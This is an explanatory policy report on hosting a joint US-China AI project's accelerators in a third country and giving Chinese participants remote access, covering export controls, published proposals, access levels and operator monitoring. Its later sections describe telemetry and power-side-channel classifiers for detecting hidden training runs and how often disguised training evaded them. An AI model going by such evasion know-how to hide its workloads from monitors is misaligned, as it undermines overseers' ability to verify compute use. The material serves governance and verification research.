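# Hosting a joint AI project's computers outside China and giving Chinese participants remote access

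## What does it mean to host a joint project's computers outside China and let Chinese participants log in?

Under some proposals, China would join an international project in which several governments pool money, researchers and computers to build advanced AI systems. The strongest chips for this work come from US companies, especially Nvidia, and the United States requires a licence to export them to China or to any company headquartered there. Installing the project's computers in China would therefore require the US government to approve the kind of shipment it has restricted since October 2022.

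One possible compromise is to keep the project's chips outside China, in a data centre in a third country, and let Chinese participants use them over a network, much as a company uses a cloud provider's computers. China would contribute money, staff or its own chips and get computing time or finished results in return. This arrangement is usually called remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving the chips themselves.

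### Chips, weights and clusters

An AI accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images and running games. GPUs also suit any other job that splits into many small parallel calculations.

AI is such a job. A model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its model weights, and training is the process that sets them. The developer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the right one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more, running for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the weights stay fixed and the chips calculate an answer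 to each request. A single answer takes little computation, but serving millions of users, or thousands of AI agents working around the clock, can occupy as many chips as the training did.

The weights matter for a joint project because they are a file that can be copied. Anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough chips can run the model anywhere, without the machines that trained it. A participant who cannot take the project's chips home might still be able to copy the weights.

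Operators mount accelerators in servers, commonly eight to a server, and connect the servers into a cluster with a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work together on one training run. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so a thousand accelerators on a fast shared network are far more useful for training than a thousand spread across ten sites.

Most people who use such clusters rent access to them, and the kind of access varies. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets an answer from the provider's model and has no control over what the chips do. A customer who buys infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gets raw computing capacity, installs its own software and can train its own model. The remote access that worries US officials is mostly IaaS.

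### What the United States controls, and why

An export licence is a permission that a seller must get from the government before shipping a listed product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules still apply after the product leaves the United States. A foreign company may also need a licence to resell an Nvidia server to a buyer in another country or transfer it to a new owner in the same country, so putting a data centre in a third country does not by itself avoid US law. Controlled accelerators are AI chips, and the servers containing them, that nobody may send to China or to companies headquartered there without a licence.

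BIS decides which chips to control largely by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Multiplying by the length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

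TPP measures only arithmetic. Nvidia's later H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but has more and faster memory, so it does better at inference. Its TPP is practically identical to the H100's. In *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, Reuters listed a TPP of 15,840 for the H200 and 12,032 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the most advanced Chinese chip.

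The original reasons for the export controls were mostly about weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which announced the first rules, argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction and other military systems, speed up military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's review of the whole period, describes a wider effort, advancing "in fits and starts", to limit the computing power that companies based in China can get for frontier AI models, both civilian and military. BIS restated its reasons in November 2026 in the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It was now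 concerned about large-scale computing power itself, because whoever has it can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms or disinformation. This concern is more about the models than the machines, so it applies to a model trained on rented chips abroad as much as to one trained in Beijing.

The controls have never completely banned US accelerators. Since January 2026 BIS has considered exports of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China case by case, as the Institute for Progress reports; both chips date from 2024. President Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That same week he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, might follow in two or three years, once they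 are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates the performance gap under the older rules at a factor of 23.6 and calculates that the relaxation then under discussion could cut it to 3.54. So beyond what Chinese companies might buy under licence, a cluster abroad could offer China mainly newer chips and more of them in one place.

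### A cluster abroad and a login in Beijing

Suppose a joint project installs 10,000 H100s in a data centre in a third country. A research institute in Beijing pays a tenth of the cost and receives a tenth of the computing time. A real project would probably use newer chips and more of them, but the H100 keeps the sums easy.

A researcher at the institute writes a training program on a computer in Beijing, logs in to the data centre over an encrypted connection, uploads the program and any data it needs, and requests 500 accelerators for three days. Scheduling software queues the request with those of the other members and starts the job when enough chips are free. From Beijing, the researcher monitors the model's error and can stop the job if it isn't falling. When the run ends, the new weights are stored in the data centre. Whether the researcher can download them depends on what the members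 agreed and what the operator's systems allow, because the hosting arrangement alone doesn't determine this.

No chip has entered China, but the institute has had the use of 1,000 H100s on average over a year. BIS measures a group of chips by aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' scores, which is about 158 million for the whole cluster and about 15.8 million for the institute's tenth. Although the cluster is modest, the institute's share exceeds the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule, which is roughly 750 H100s or H200s by the calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

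Similar commercial arrangements already exist. As US controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of the largest importers of advanced US chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared able to rent time on them in nearby countries. BIS now says its rules have forbidden this since 2023.

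Unlike in those rentals, the Chinese party in a joint project would be a member rather than a customer. A customer pays for computing time and trains its own model, with no further obligation to the operator. A member would have some say in what the project builds and a claim on the result, and would presumably accept more supervision in exchange. People disagree about whether this difference should count in a joint project's favour under the controls, since the chips provide the same computing power either way.

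### Where things stood in autumn 2026

No publicly known project works this way as of December 2026. The United States and China do have an agreement to talk.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, the leaders set up a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's State Council published matching commitments, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On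 AI* (2026) presents beside the American text. Both commitments are about exchanging information rather than building anything together.

American officials tried to keep cooperation with China on AI narrow. Trump told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation at all, but thought a system for notifying each other of incidents was within reach. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, noted that even this would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, and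 then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed. He thinks China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the meeting the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain always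 under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on his return but gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, although its foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the new rule.

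Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials, but his department was also behind the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The talks are therefore not a sign that the chip controls are about to soften. Trump also told reporters after Shenzhen that he would not allow US companies to build data centres outside the country, and announced penalties for those that try. If that became firm policy, a joint project could hardly rely on a US company to build its cluster abroad.

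An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order's definition of SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in the November rule is therefore an ordinary AI chip. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The Chinese text of the September agreement uses "AI" where the American text uses "SI".

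Whether hosting the computers in a third country could bring China into a joint project depends first on what remote users can do with the chips, what the operator can see or stop, and how US rules treat remote access. It also depends on whether computing time would give China what the chip controls withhold, and whether China would pay for machines that another government could order switched off.

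## Which joint projects have been proposed, and where would their computers be?

Plans for joint AI projects come mainly from academics and think tanks, and they differ most over China's role. In one, China is an equal partner, while in others it could join late, at a lower rank or not at all. Few give much detail about where the computers would be.

In September 2026 Elon Musk made a smaller proposal, that the leading American and Chinese companies evaluate each other's models before release (Ruberry 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Each company could keep its own computers, so the proposal doesn't involve a joint project.

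### Would China be a member?

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the most far-reaching proposal. They argue that a race to build the strongest AI is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Nuclear rivals handled a similar problem by agreeing to limit their weapons. Goldstein and Salib think limiting AI would give up too much, since the models with military uses are the same ones that could cure diseases and speed up science. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could end the race at any time by giving its model to the one behind.

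Neither government in a joint project could be sure the other wasn't keeping a better model to itself. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a top lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments put their AI money into the merged lab so that its model is the best in the world. This would leave much of the problem in place, because a government that could hide a better model could perhaps hide a better lab. The arrangement would also last only as long as the merged lab stayed ahead of every other company in both countries.

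Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. To restrict rival labs, members would not train any model using more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, unless the project approved. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would need more than three years at their theoretical top speed to perform that many.

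China could join this "Intelsat for AGI" later, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join.

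The voting rules would let China vote but not veto decisions. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that keep to the rules would share 10%, and anyone else, including companies, could buy parts of the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Even if China bought the whole 23%, the founders would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without China. The United States and China together would have 75%, but they would need the agreement of six of the nine founders.

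China would also have reasons to cooperate even if it didn't join. Countries that don't join but agree to stop training frontier models would get a small share of the equity and restricted use of the project's models. If a country refused, the project would cut it out of trade in AI, and MacAskill mentions China and Russia as countries that chip suppliers might promise not to sell to. He describes the note as a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

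In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, sketches a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in which companies and countries would pool their work on the most capable systems. The United States would lead, its close allies and the main chip-making countries would join early, and every country would eventually take part. Brundage calls the China question "critical" because of China's strength in AI and Taiwan's place in the chip supply chain, but would leave it open for a while, though not for very long. Members would first build chips and data centres so secure that even a state couldn't steal the model weights, then agree on how to develop the technology safely, and only then work together to make the models more capable. Brundage thinks that if the security work goes well and in public view, there is a serious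 possibility of including both the United States and China. Admitting a rival would be less risky by then, since a member could take less away.

Others think the risk of espionage rules China out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the usual precedents for scientific cooperation between rivals, such as CERN and the International Space Station, fit badly because they had no significant military use, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable" and proposes one between the United States, its allies and Western companies. Belfield sees the F-35 fighter as a closer precedent, for which allies shared the cost and got access in tiers while the United States stayed in charge.

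Belfield's paper also describes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which any country that accepted international safeguards on AI could import advanced chips. Belfield suggests that joining this agreement might be a condition for joining the allied project, and notes that it would give China a way to get the existing controls loosened if others could verify its assurances. China would stay out of the project but might get the chips, which is the reverse of hosting a joint project abroad.

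Other plans are for countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) leaves both out and is aimed at "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The project proposed in the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would start with European states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Its tiers of membership would let more countries join later while protecting sensitive technology, but the centre doesn't name China as a candidate.

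### Where the computers would stand

Goldstein and Salib name no site and don't discuss export controls. They expect both governments to help the lab quickly gather the world's largest stock of computing power, which leaves open whether any of it would be in China. But the way they want the lab to work suggests a shared building. They want American and Chinese researchers to trade ideas the way engineers do at Silicon Valley house parties, and they count the resulting leaks as a benefit. Researchers who log in from Beijing would miss much of this informal exchange.

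MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The United States would get half partly for political reasons and partly because electricity there is cheaper than in most of the other founding countries and the supply is easier to expand. China could not host any of the computers because it would not be a founder. A project with Chinese participation would therefore run on computers outside China, which is half of the compromise this report examines.

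The draft treaty would let members buy frontier chips, with "H100s or better" as the example. If China got this benefit, it could put the chips in its own data centres and would have little need for remote access to anyone else's. A US government that wanted to keep its chip controls would have to withhold the benefit from China, leaving it with a share of the profits and a minority vote. Computing time in the project's data centres would be an obvious substitute, but MacAskill doesn't propose it.

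Belfield would build the clusters in the United States, where the energy and most of the AI companies are, and have the US national security community guard them. Belfield also considers spreading the computers over several countries, but this would make it harder to protect information and to convince outsiders that no secret training run was under way. Training would probably also be slower. In one experiment Belfield cites, training a small model of 1.3 billion weights on scattered machines took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

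Abecassis and colleagues prefer a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. They would let the partnership rent computing power at the start, but want it to rely as little as possible on foreign-owned machines or machines in non-member countries. They worry that a foreign provider could tamper with a model, fail to keep data secure or cut off access if relations got worse. China would have more reason to worry about this than the friendly middle powers they have in mind, most of which are on good terms with the American companies they would rent from.

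Brundage says only that the project might be physically decentralised, but also argues, with CERN as the main example, that a project can concentrate capabilities in one place while spreading power over them. A project with Chinese members and a data centre in a third country would depend on this being possible.

*'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase*, a November 2026 editorial in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, floated the opposite arrangement, with the computers in China. It took up an online joke that American companies might have to build their data centres there because local opposition and slow grid connections were holding them up at home. According to the estimates it quoted, a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 12 months to build in China and more than three years in the United States, and costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt against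 $8 million to $12 million. Shipping controlled accelerators to such a site would need the licences that hosting outside China is meant to avoid. But if the estimates are roughly right, keeping the computers out of China would deprive a joint project of cheap construction and ample power, which are among the most valuable things China could bring. The chip debate tends to ignore this loss.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. They probably rent some capacity in the United States too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Carnegie guesses that they prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical means of collecting intelligence at home. If so, a project with half or all of its computers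 in the United States, as MacAskill and Belfield want, would be less attractive to China than one with its computers in, say, Malaysia, even with the same chips and quotas.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a joint project that would put its controlled accelerators in a third country and let Chinese participants log in from China. The literature is scattered, so such a proposal may exist. The closest matches are MacAskill's plan, for the location of the computers, and the Southeast Asian rentals, for remote access.

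### Who would run them and who would get the model

Under MacAskill's plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models, which the project would own. Two safeguards would stop any one country from seizing the models. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the weights would also be encrypted and divided among the founding countries, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. China would have neither a kill switch nor a share of the weights. MacAskill designed both safeguards mainly against the United States, which might otherwise take over the data centres on its territory once AGI existed.

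Goldstein and Salib propose fine-tuning one base model into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further for a particular purpose. They don't say who would keep the weights, but they seem to assume that each country would have its own copy, since they argue that sharing a model is free.

Most of the remaining plans would have a central project share its model, with varying degrees of caution. Belfield suggests that users in participating countries could send requests to the project's own computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over a network. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the model and serve their own users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches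 uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. Brundage would grade access by risk. Everyone could use the most capable model remotely, with a limit on requests, and weaker versions more freely. Weaker models could also be sent to secure data centres around the world, and anyone could download some of them. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders but assume for illustration that the project would license its models.

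Most of these passages are about allies or poorer countries, but negotiators would have the same options for a Chinese member. They could let China use the model, give it the model itself, or give it computing power to make its own.

### Four possible designs

The published plans leave too many gaps to compare them directly on third-country hosting. It is easier to compare four simplified designs that borrow from the plans, though nobody has proposed them in exactly this form. The designs differ in who owns the chips and how much China is allowed to do with them.

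In a user-access design, a US or allied company owns and runs a data centre in a third country, and Chinese participants log in under a quota, as in the earlier example of the Beijing institute with a tenth of 10,000 H100s. This needs no new institution, since cloud companies already sell computing time this way, and the members would only have to agree on the quota and on what users may run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper that Belfield co-wrote, describes the most general form of a joint project as a body that simply provides computing resources for large research projects. The drawback for China is that it would be a customer in most respects that matter, because the company would answer to its own government and China would have no vote on the rules.

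A treaty-body design replaces the company with an international organisation that holds the chips. Member governments sign a treaty, pay their shares and appoint a board, and the organisation's staff or a contractor run the cluster. China would be a paying member with a vote. The best precedent is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that ITER's seven funding members include the United States, China and Russia. The same paper suggests that an AI project could pause between phases if any participant had serious concerns about safety or security, which would give China more influence than its votes alone. Belfield's objection applies fully here, because ITER's members are not sharing a technology with immediate military uses.

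Smaller bodies have begun to share computing power across borders for uses that raise little concern. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the International Computing and AI Network, a Swiss initiative that pools partners' computers, data and researchers for work on climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid. A body that did only safety research would be another modest start, though Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that even this would need its own technical infrastructure, possibly including data centres. China might find it easier to join bodies like these than one that trains frontier models, but it would also gain less from them.

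The split-hardware design keeps the controlled accelerators in third countries and gives a separate share of the work to Chinese chips such as Huawei's, either in the same country or in China. A single training run spread between Malaysia and Inner Mongolia would spend much of its time waiting for data, so it is more practical to divide the work by type. Abecassis and colleagues propose a similar division for their own partnership, whose members could network several data centres for the largest training runs while each facility handled fine-tuning and inference on its own. In a project with China, the controlled accelerators might train the model while the Chinese chips tested it, produced training data or answered users. Brundage suggests that wary participants raise their contributions in turn, with one committing 1% of its computing power, another matching it, and the first then going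 to 3%. Chinese chips could be added to a project in the same gradual way.

Under the output-only design, China gets no login. It contributes money, data or something else of value, and in return gets either answers through an API or a copy of the finished model. The operator can cut off the API at any time but can't take back a copy. Most of the published plans offer outsiders some version of the API, and this would be the easiest design for Washington to accept. But Chinese researchers would learn little about how to train such a model, and it isn't clear why China would contribute in exchange for a service it might be able to buy or build itself.

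| Design | Owner of the chips | Operator | Site | China's contribution | China's access | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-access | US or allied company | The same company | Third country | Money | Login under a quota | Stored with the operator; downloads depend on the agreement |
| Treaty-body | International organisation | Its staff or a contractor | Member state other than China | Money, staff | Login or on-site work, under rules China helps to set | The organisation, perhaps in encrypted parts spread among members |
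| Split-hardware | Company or organisation for controlled accelerators; Chinese owner for Chinese chips | Each owner runs its own | Controlled accelerators in third countries; Chinese chips there or in China | Chips, electricity, engineers | Full use of its own chips, limited or no use of the others | Both sides, if chips in China run the model |
| Output-only | Other members | Other members | Third country | Money, data | Answers through an API, or a copy of the model | Other members; also China if it gets a copy |

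### Could the two countries split inference equally?

Goldstein and Salib also want the United States and China to split computing power for inference roughly equally, a condition that can be used to judge all four designs. They argue that having the best model is of little use without the chips to run it. A country with 1/10,000 of its rival's computing power can run only 1/10,000 as many copies of the same model, which for most purposes makes it much weaker.

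They don't say whether this means the lab's own computers or all the computers the two countries have. Their reasoning suggests the countries' totals, because a rival has the same advantage even if some of its chips don't belong to the lab.

Suppose it does mean the totals, and all controlled accelerators stay outside China. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power in 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%. Each country would be entitled to half of the combined 90%, or 45%. China could run 15 of its 45 points at home but would need machines abroad for the other 30, so two-thirds of its AI use would depend on remote inference. The figures are rough, a year old and include chips that do training, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

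The narrower reading is less restrictive. If the lab has 10,000 H100s outside China, an equal split entitles China to the output of 5,000 of them, and using that output from China is remote inference. The lab could avoid this by installing as much computing power inside China as it has outside, with chips that need no American licence. By TPP, matching 10,000 H100s would take about 13,200 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which China could presumably supply. TPP ignores memory, so the true number could be quite different. With a million H100s abroad, closer to the scale of a frontier project, the lab would need about 1.3 million Ascends. Abecassis and colleagues' chart of AI computing power in October 2025 shows only 231,000 H100-equivalents in all of China.

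If controlled accelerators are banned in China, the split can be equal only if China accepts remote inference or Chinese chips can match the foreign ones on their own. Chinese chips could do this for a small project, but in 2025 they were far from able to do it for a large one. The only other way to make the shares equal would be for the American side to leave most of its chips idle.

The same choice largely decides who holds the weights. If Chinese users send their requests to a data centre abroad, the weights can stay outside China. If Chinese chips in China process the requests, a copy of the weights must be in China too, and nobody can take it back. A negotiator who wants to keep both the chips and the weights out of China is therefore asking China to run the joint model entirely on other people's computers.

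Goldstein and Salib want the split so that neither country can dominate the other. If only the other side could switch off China's half, the split would be hard to call equal and would serve that purpose less well. MacAskill's kill switches could be a partial remedy. If China held one too, it could shut down the American half of the project's computers in return. But Washington seems unlikely to agree to that, since MacAskill himself thinks it wouldn't accept China as a founding member.

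## What can a remote user do, and what can the operator see, limit or switch off?

Remote access to a data centre can mean anything from full control of a thousand chips to a box for typing questions. The four designs put Chinese participants at different points between these extremes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies already know about their customers and how they could help enforce AI rules. It finds that an operator can measure quite well how much computing a customer does and can often tell roughly what kind, but can't tell what the computing is for without access to the customer's code and data.

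### Four levels of access

Renting whole servers, as IaaS customers do, gives the user the most freedom. The Beijing institute from the earlier example could write its own training program, bring its own data and train any model that its 1,000 H100s can handle. Cloud companies usually design their services so that they can't inspect a customer's code or data.

On a managed cluster, the user submits a program to scheduling software and waits for the result, as the researcher in Beijing did when requesting 500 accelerators for three days. The user writes the program and so decides what to train. But the operator runs the storage, network and system software, so it can refuse a job, stop it halfway or keep the new weights from leaving the cluster. It can also read the code if the members agree to inspections. A managed cluster seems a better starting point for a joint project than renting out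 whole servers, because researchers give up little. Scientific supercomputers have worked this way for decades.

A managed fine-tuning service lets the user do much less. The user uploads examples and chooses a few settings, and the operator's software adjusts an existing model. The user can't redesign the model or train a new one, and normally uses the adjusted model through an API without receiving its weights. China could use such a service to shape the Chinese version of the model that Goldstein and Salib want, without holding a copy.

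At the most restricted level, the user sends questions to a finished model and gets answers. The operator can log every exchange and refuse any request, but it can't control what happens to the answers once it has sent them. A large collection of them can serve as training data for another model.

| Level of access | What the user controls | What the operator can observe | What the user can take away |
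|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rented servers | All the software, the data and the choice of model | Identity, chip-hours, volume of network traffic, power use | Anything the connection will carry, including weights |
| Managed cluster | The program, the data and the choice of model | The same, plus the size and length of each job, and the code if inspected | Results, and weights if the operator allows it |
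| Managed fine-tuning | Examples and a few settings | The examples, the training and all later use | Answers from the adjusted model |
| Finished model | The questions | Every question and answer | Answers |

Under the user-access and treaty-body designs, China could use its share for training only if it had the access described in one of the top two rows. The output-only design corresponds to the bottom row, unless China gets a copy of the model.

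### Measuring how much a user computes

Metering is probably the operator's most dependable tool, since it relies on records that the operator keeps for billing anyway. Heim and colleagues write that the operator can either multiply the chips' top speed by the time the customer had them, or measure how heavily the customer used them.

With the simpler method, the operator could be sure, without reading any code, that the institute had not broken the 10^27-operation limit in MacAskill's plan on this cluster. At the H100's top speed, the institute's 1,000 chips can do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is about 3% of the limit. The true figure would be well below this, because no real program keeps every chip at full speed.

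The operator can use the same records to enforce a quota. The scheduling software stops assigning chips to the institute once it has used its one-tenth share. The customer can hardly falsify the count, because the operator keeps it.

The operator can't measure how much computing the institute does on other people's machines. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep records in a common format, so that a regulator could add up one customer's use across several providers. That might work for cloud companies in Malaysia and the United States. Data centres in China would presumably not be included unless the project's agreement covered them, so the project could enforce a limit on a member's computing on its own machines but would mostly have to trust the member to keep to it elsewhere.

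### Telling training from inference

If the members decide that China's quota is for running models and not for training them, the operator needs to know which the institute is doing. One physical sign of training is its energy use, which is about three times that of inference for the same amount of text, because the chips have to calculate how to change the weights as well as produce an output.

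Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It needs no access to the code, data or weights. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy over all their tests. They then disguised training as other work, using disguises the classifier had not been trained on. On the hardest ones, designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked, it caught between 43% and 87%. Training on several chips at once was harder to hide than training on one, which helps if the project's main concern is large runs. But they tested machines with at most eight chips, so their results don't show how well the method works on thousands.

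These results hold only if the readings are genuine. That is a reasonable assumption on a managed cluster, where the operator collects the readings through its own systems, but a weaker one on whole rented servers, where the user controls more of the software. The assumption fails when the operator is the one being checked. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips give outsiders few readings they can trust.

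That matters for the treaty-body design, in which members would want to check the operator as well as each other. China might reasonably ask what the other nine-tenths of the cluster is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a method that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From the power draw alone, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

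Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training, testing the classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the kinds, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with inference. Adding a rule for a telltale dip in power raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These results come from a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site. That might be easier to arrange in a neutral third country than in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

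Even the higher accuracy figures may be too low for a project between governments. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate could be prohibitive if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. At 98.2% accuracy, about 18 labels in every thousand would be wrong. Some would be false alarms, each of which would amount to accusing a partner government's institute of cheating.

The bigger limitation is that many versions of the project wouldn't need a classifier to identify training. If China joins in order to train models, the operator already knows that its jobs are training. The operator would want to know whether a model is for designing medicines or for military planning, and training either kind may draw power in the same way.

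### Approving large runs

Requiring approval fills part of this gap because users must explain a job before it starts. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the customer declares what the chips are for, the provider checks the declaration against the automatic classification, and staff follow up when the two don't match or the classification is uncertain.

The members would have to decide which runs are large enough to need this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The treaty is meant to stop frontier development, so its limits are far too strict for a project that trains frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released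 in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the level at which the ban would start. Even a modest share of a cluster could reach these limits quickly. At top speed, the institute's 1,000 H100s could reach 10^22 operations in under three hours and 10^24 in about 12 days. The researcher's three-day job on 500 chips could reach about 1.3 × 10^23, so it would need approval under these rules.

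A project could also tie reviews to growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical teams in a US government project report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows one of a list of worrying abilities, and whenever effective compute grows by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's safety rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

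Hastings-Woodhouse would let both the technical staff and the leadership call an emergency pause, and would give a board of technical experts legal authority over training new models. A project with Chinese members would have to decide whether a researcher logged in from Beijing counts as technical staff who can call a pause. There is a good case for including that researcher, who may be the first to see a dangerous result in the institute's own run. But doing so would also let one member stop the project whenever it liked.

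Where the operator can't check a user's declarations, approval depends on the user's honesty. The operator can read the code to see how large the model is, what data goes in and which tests the user runs. But a general-purpose model isn't trained for a single use, so the code can't show what its owner will do with it later.

### How fast could a model leave?

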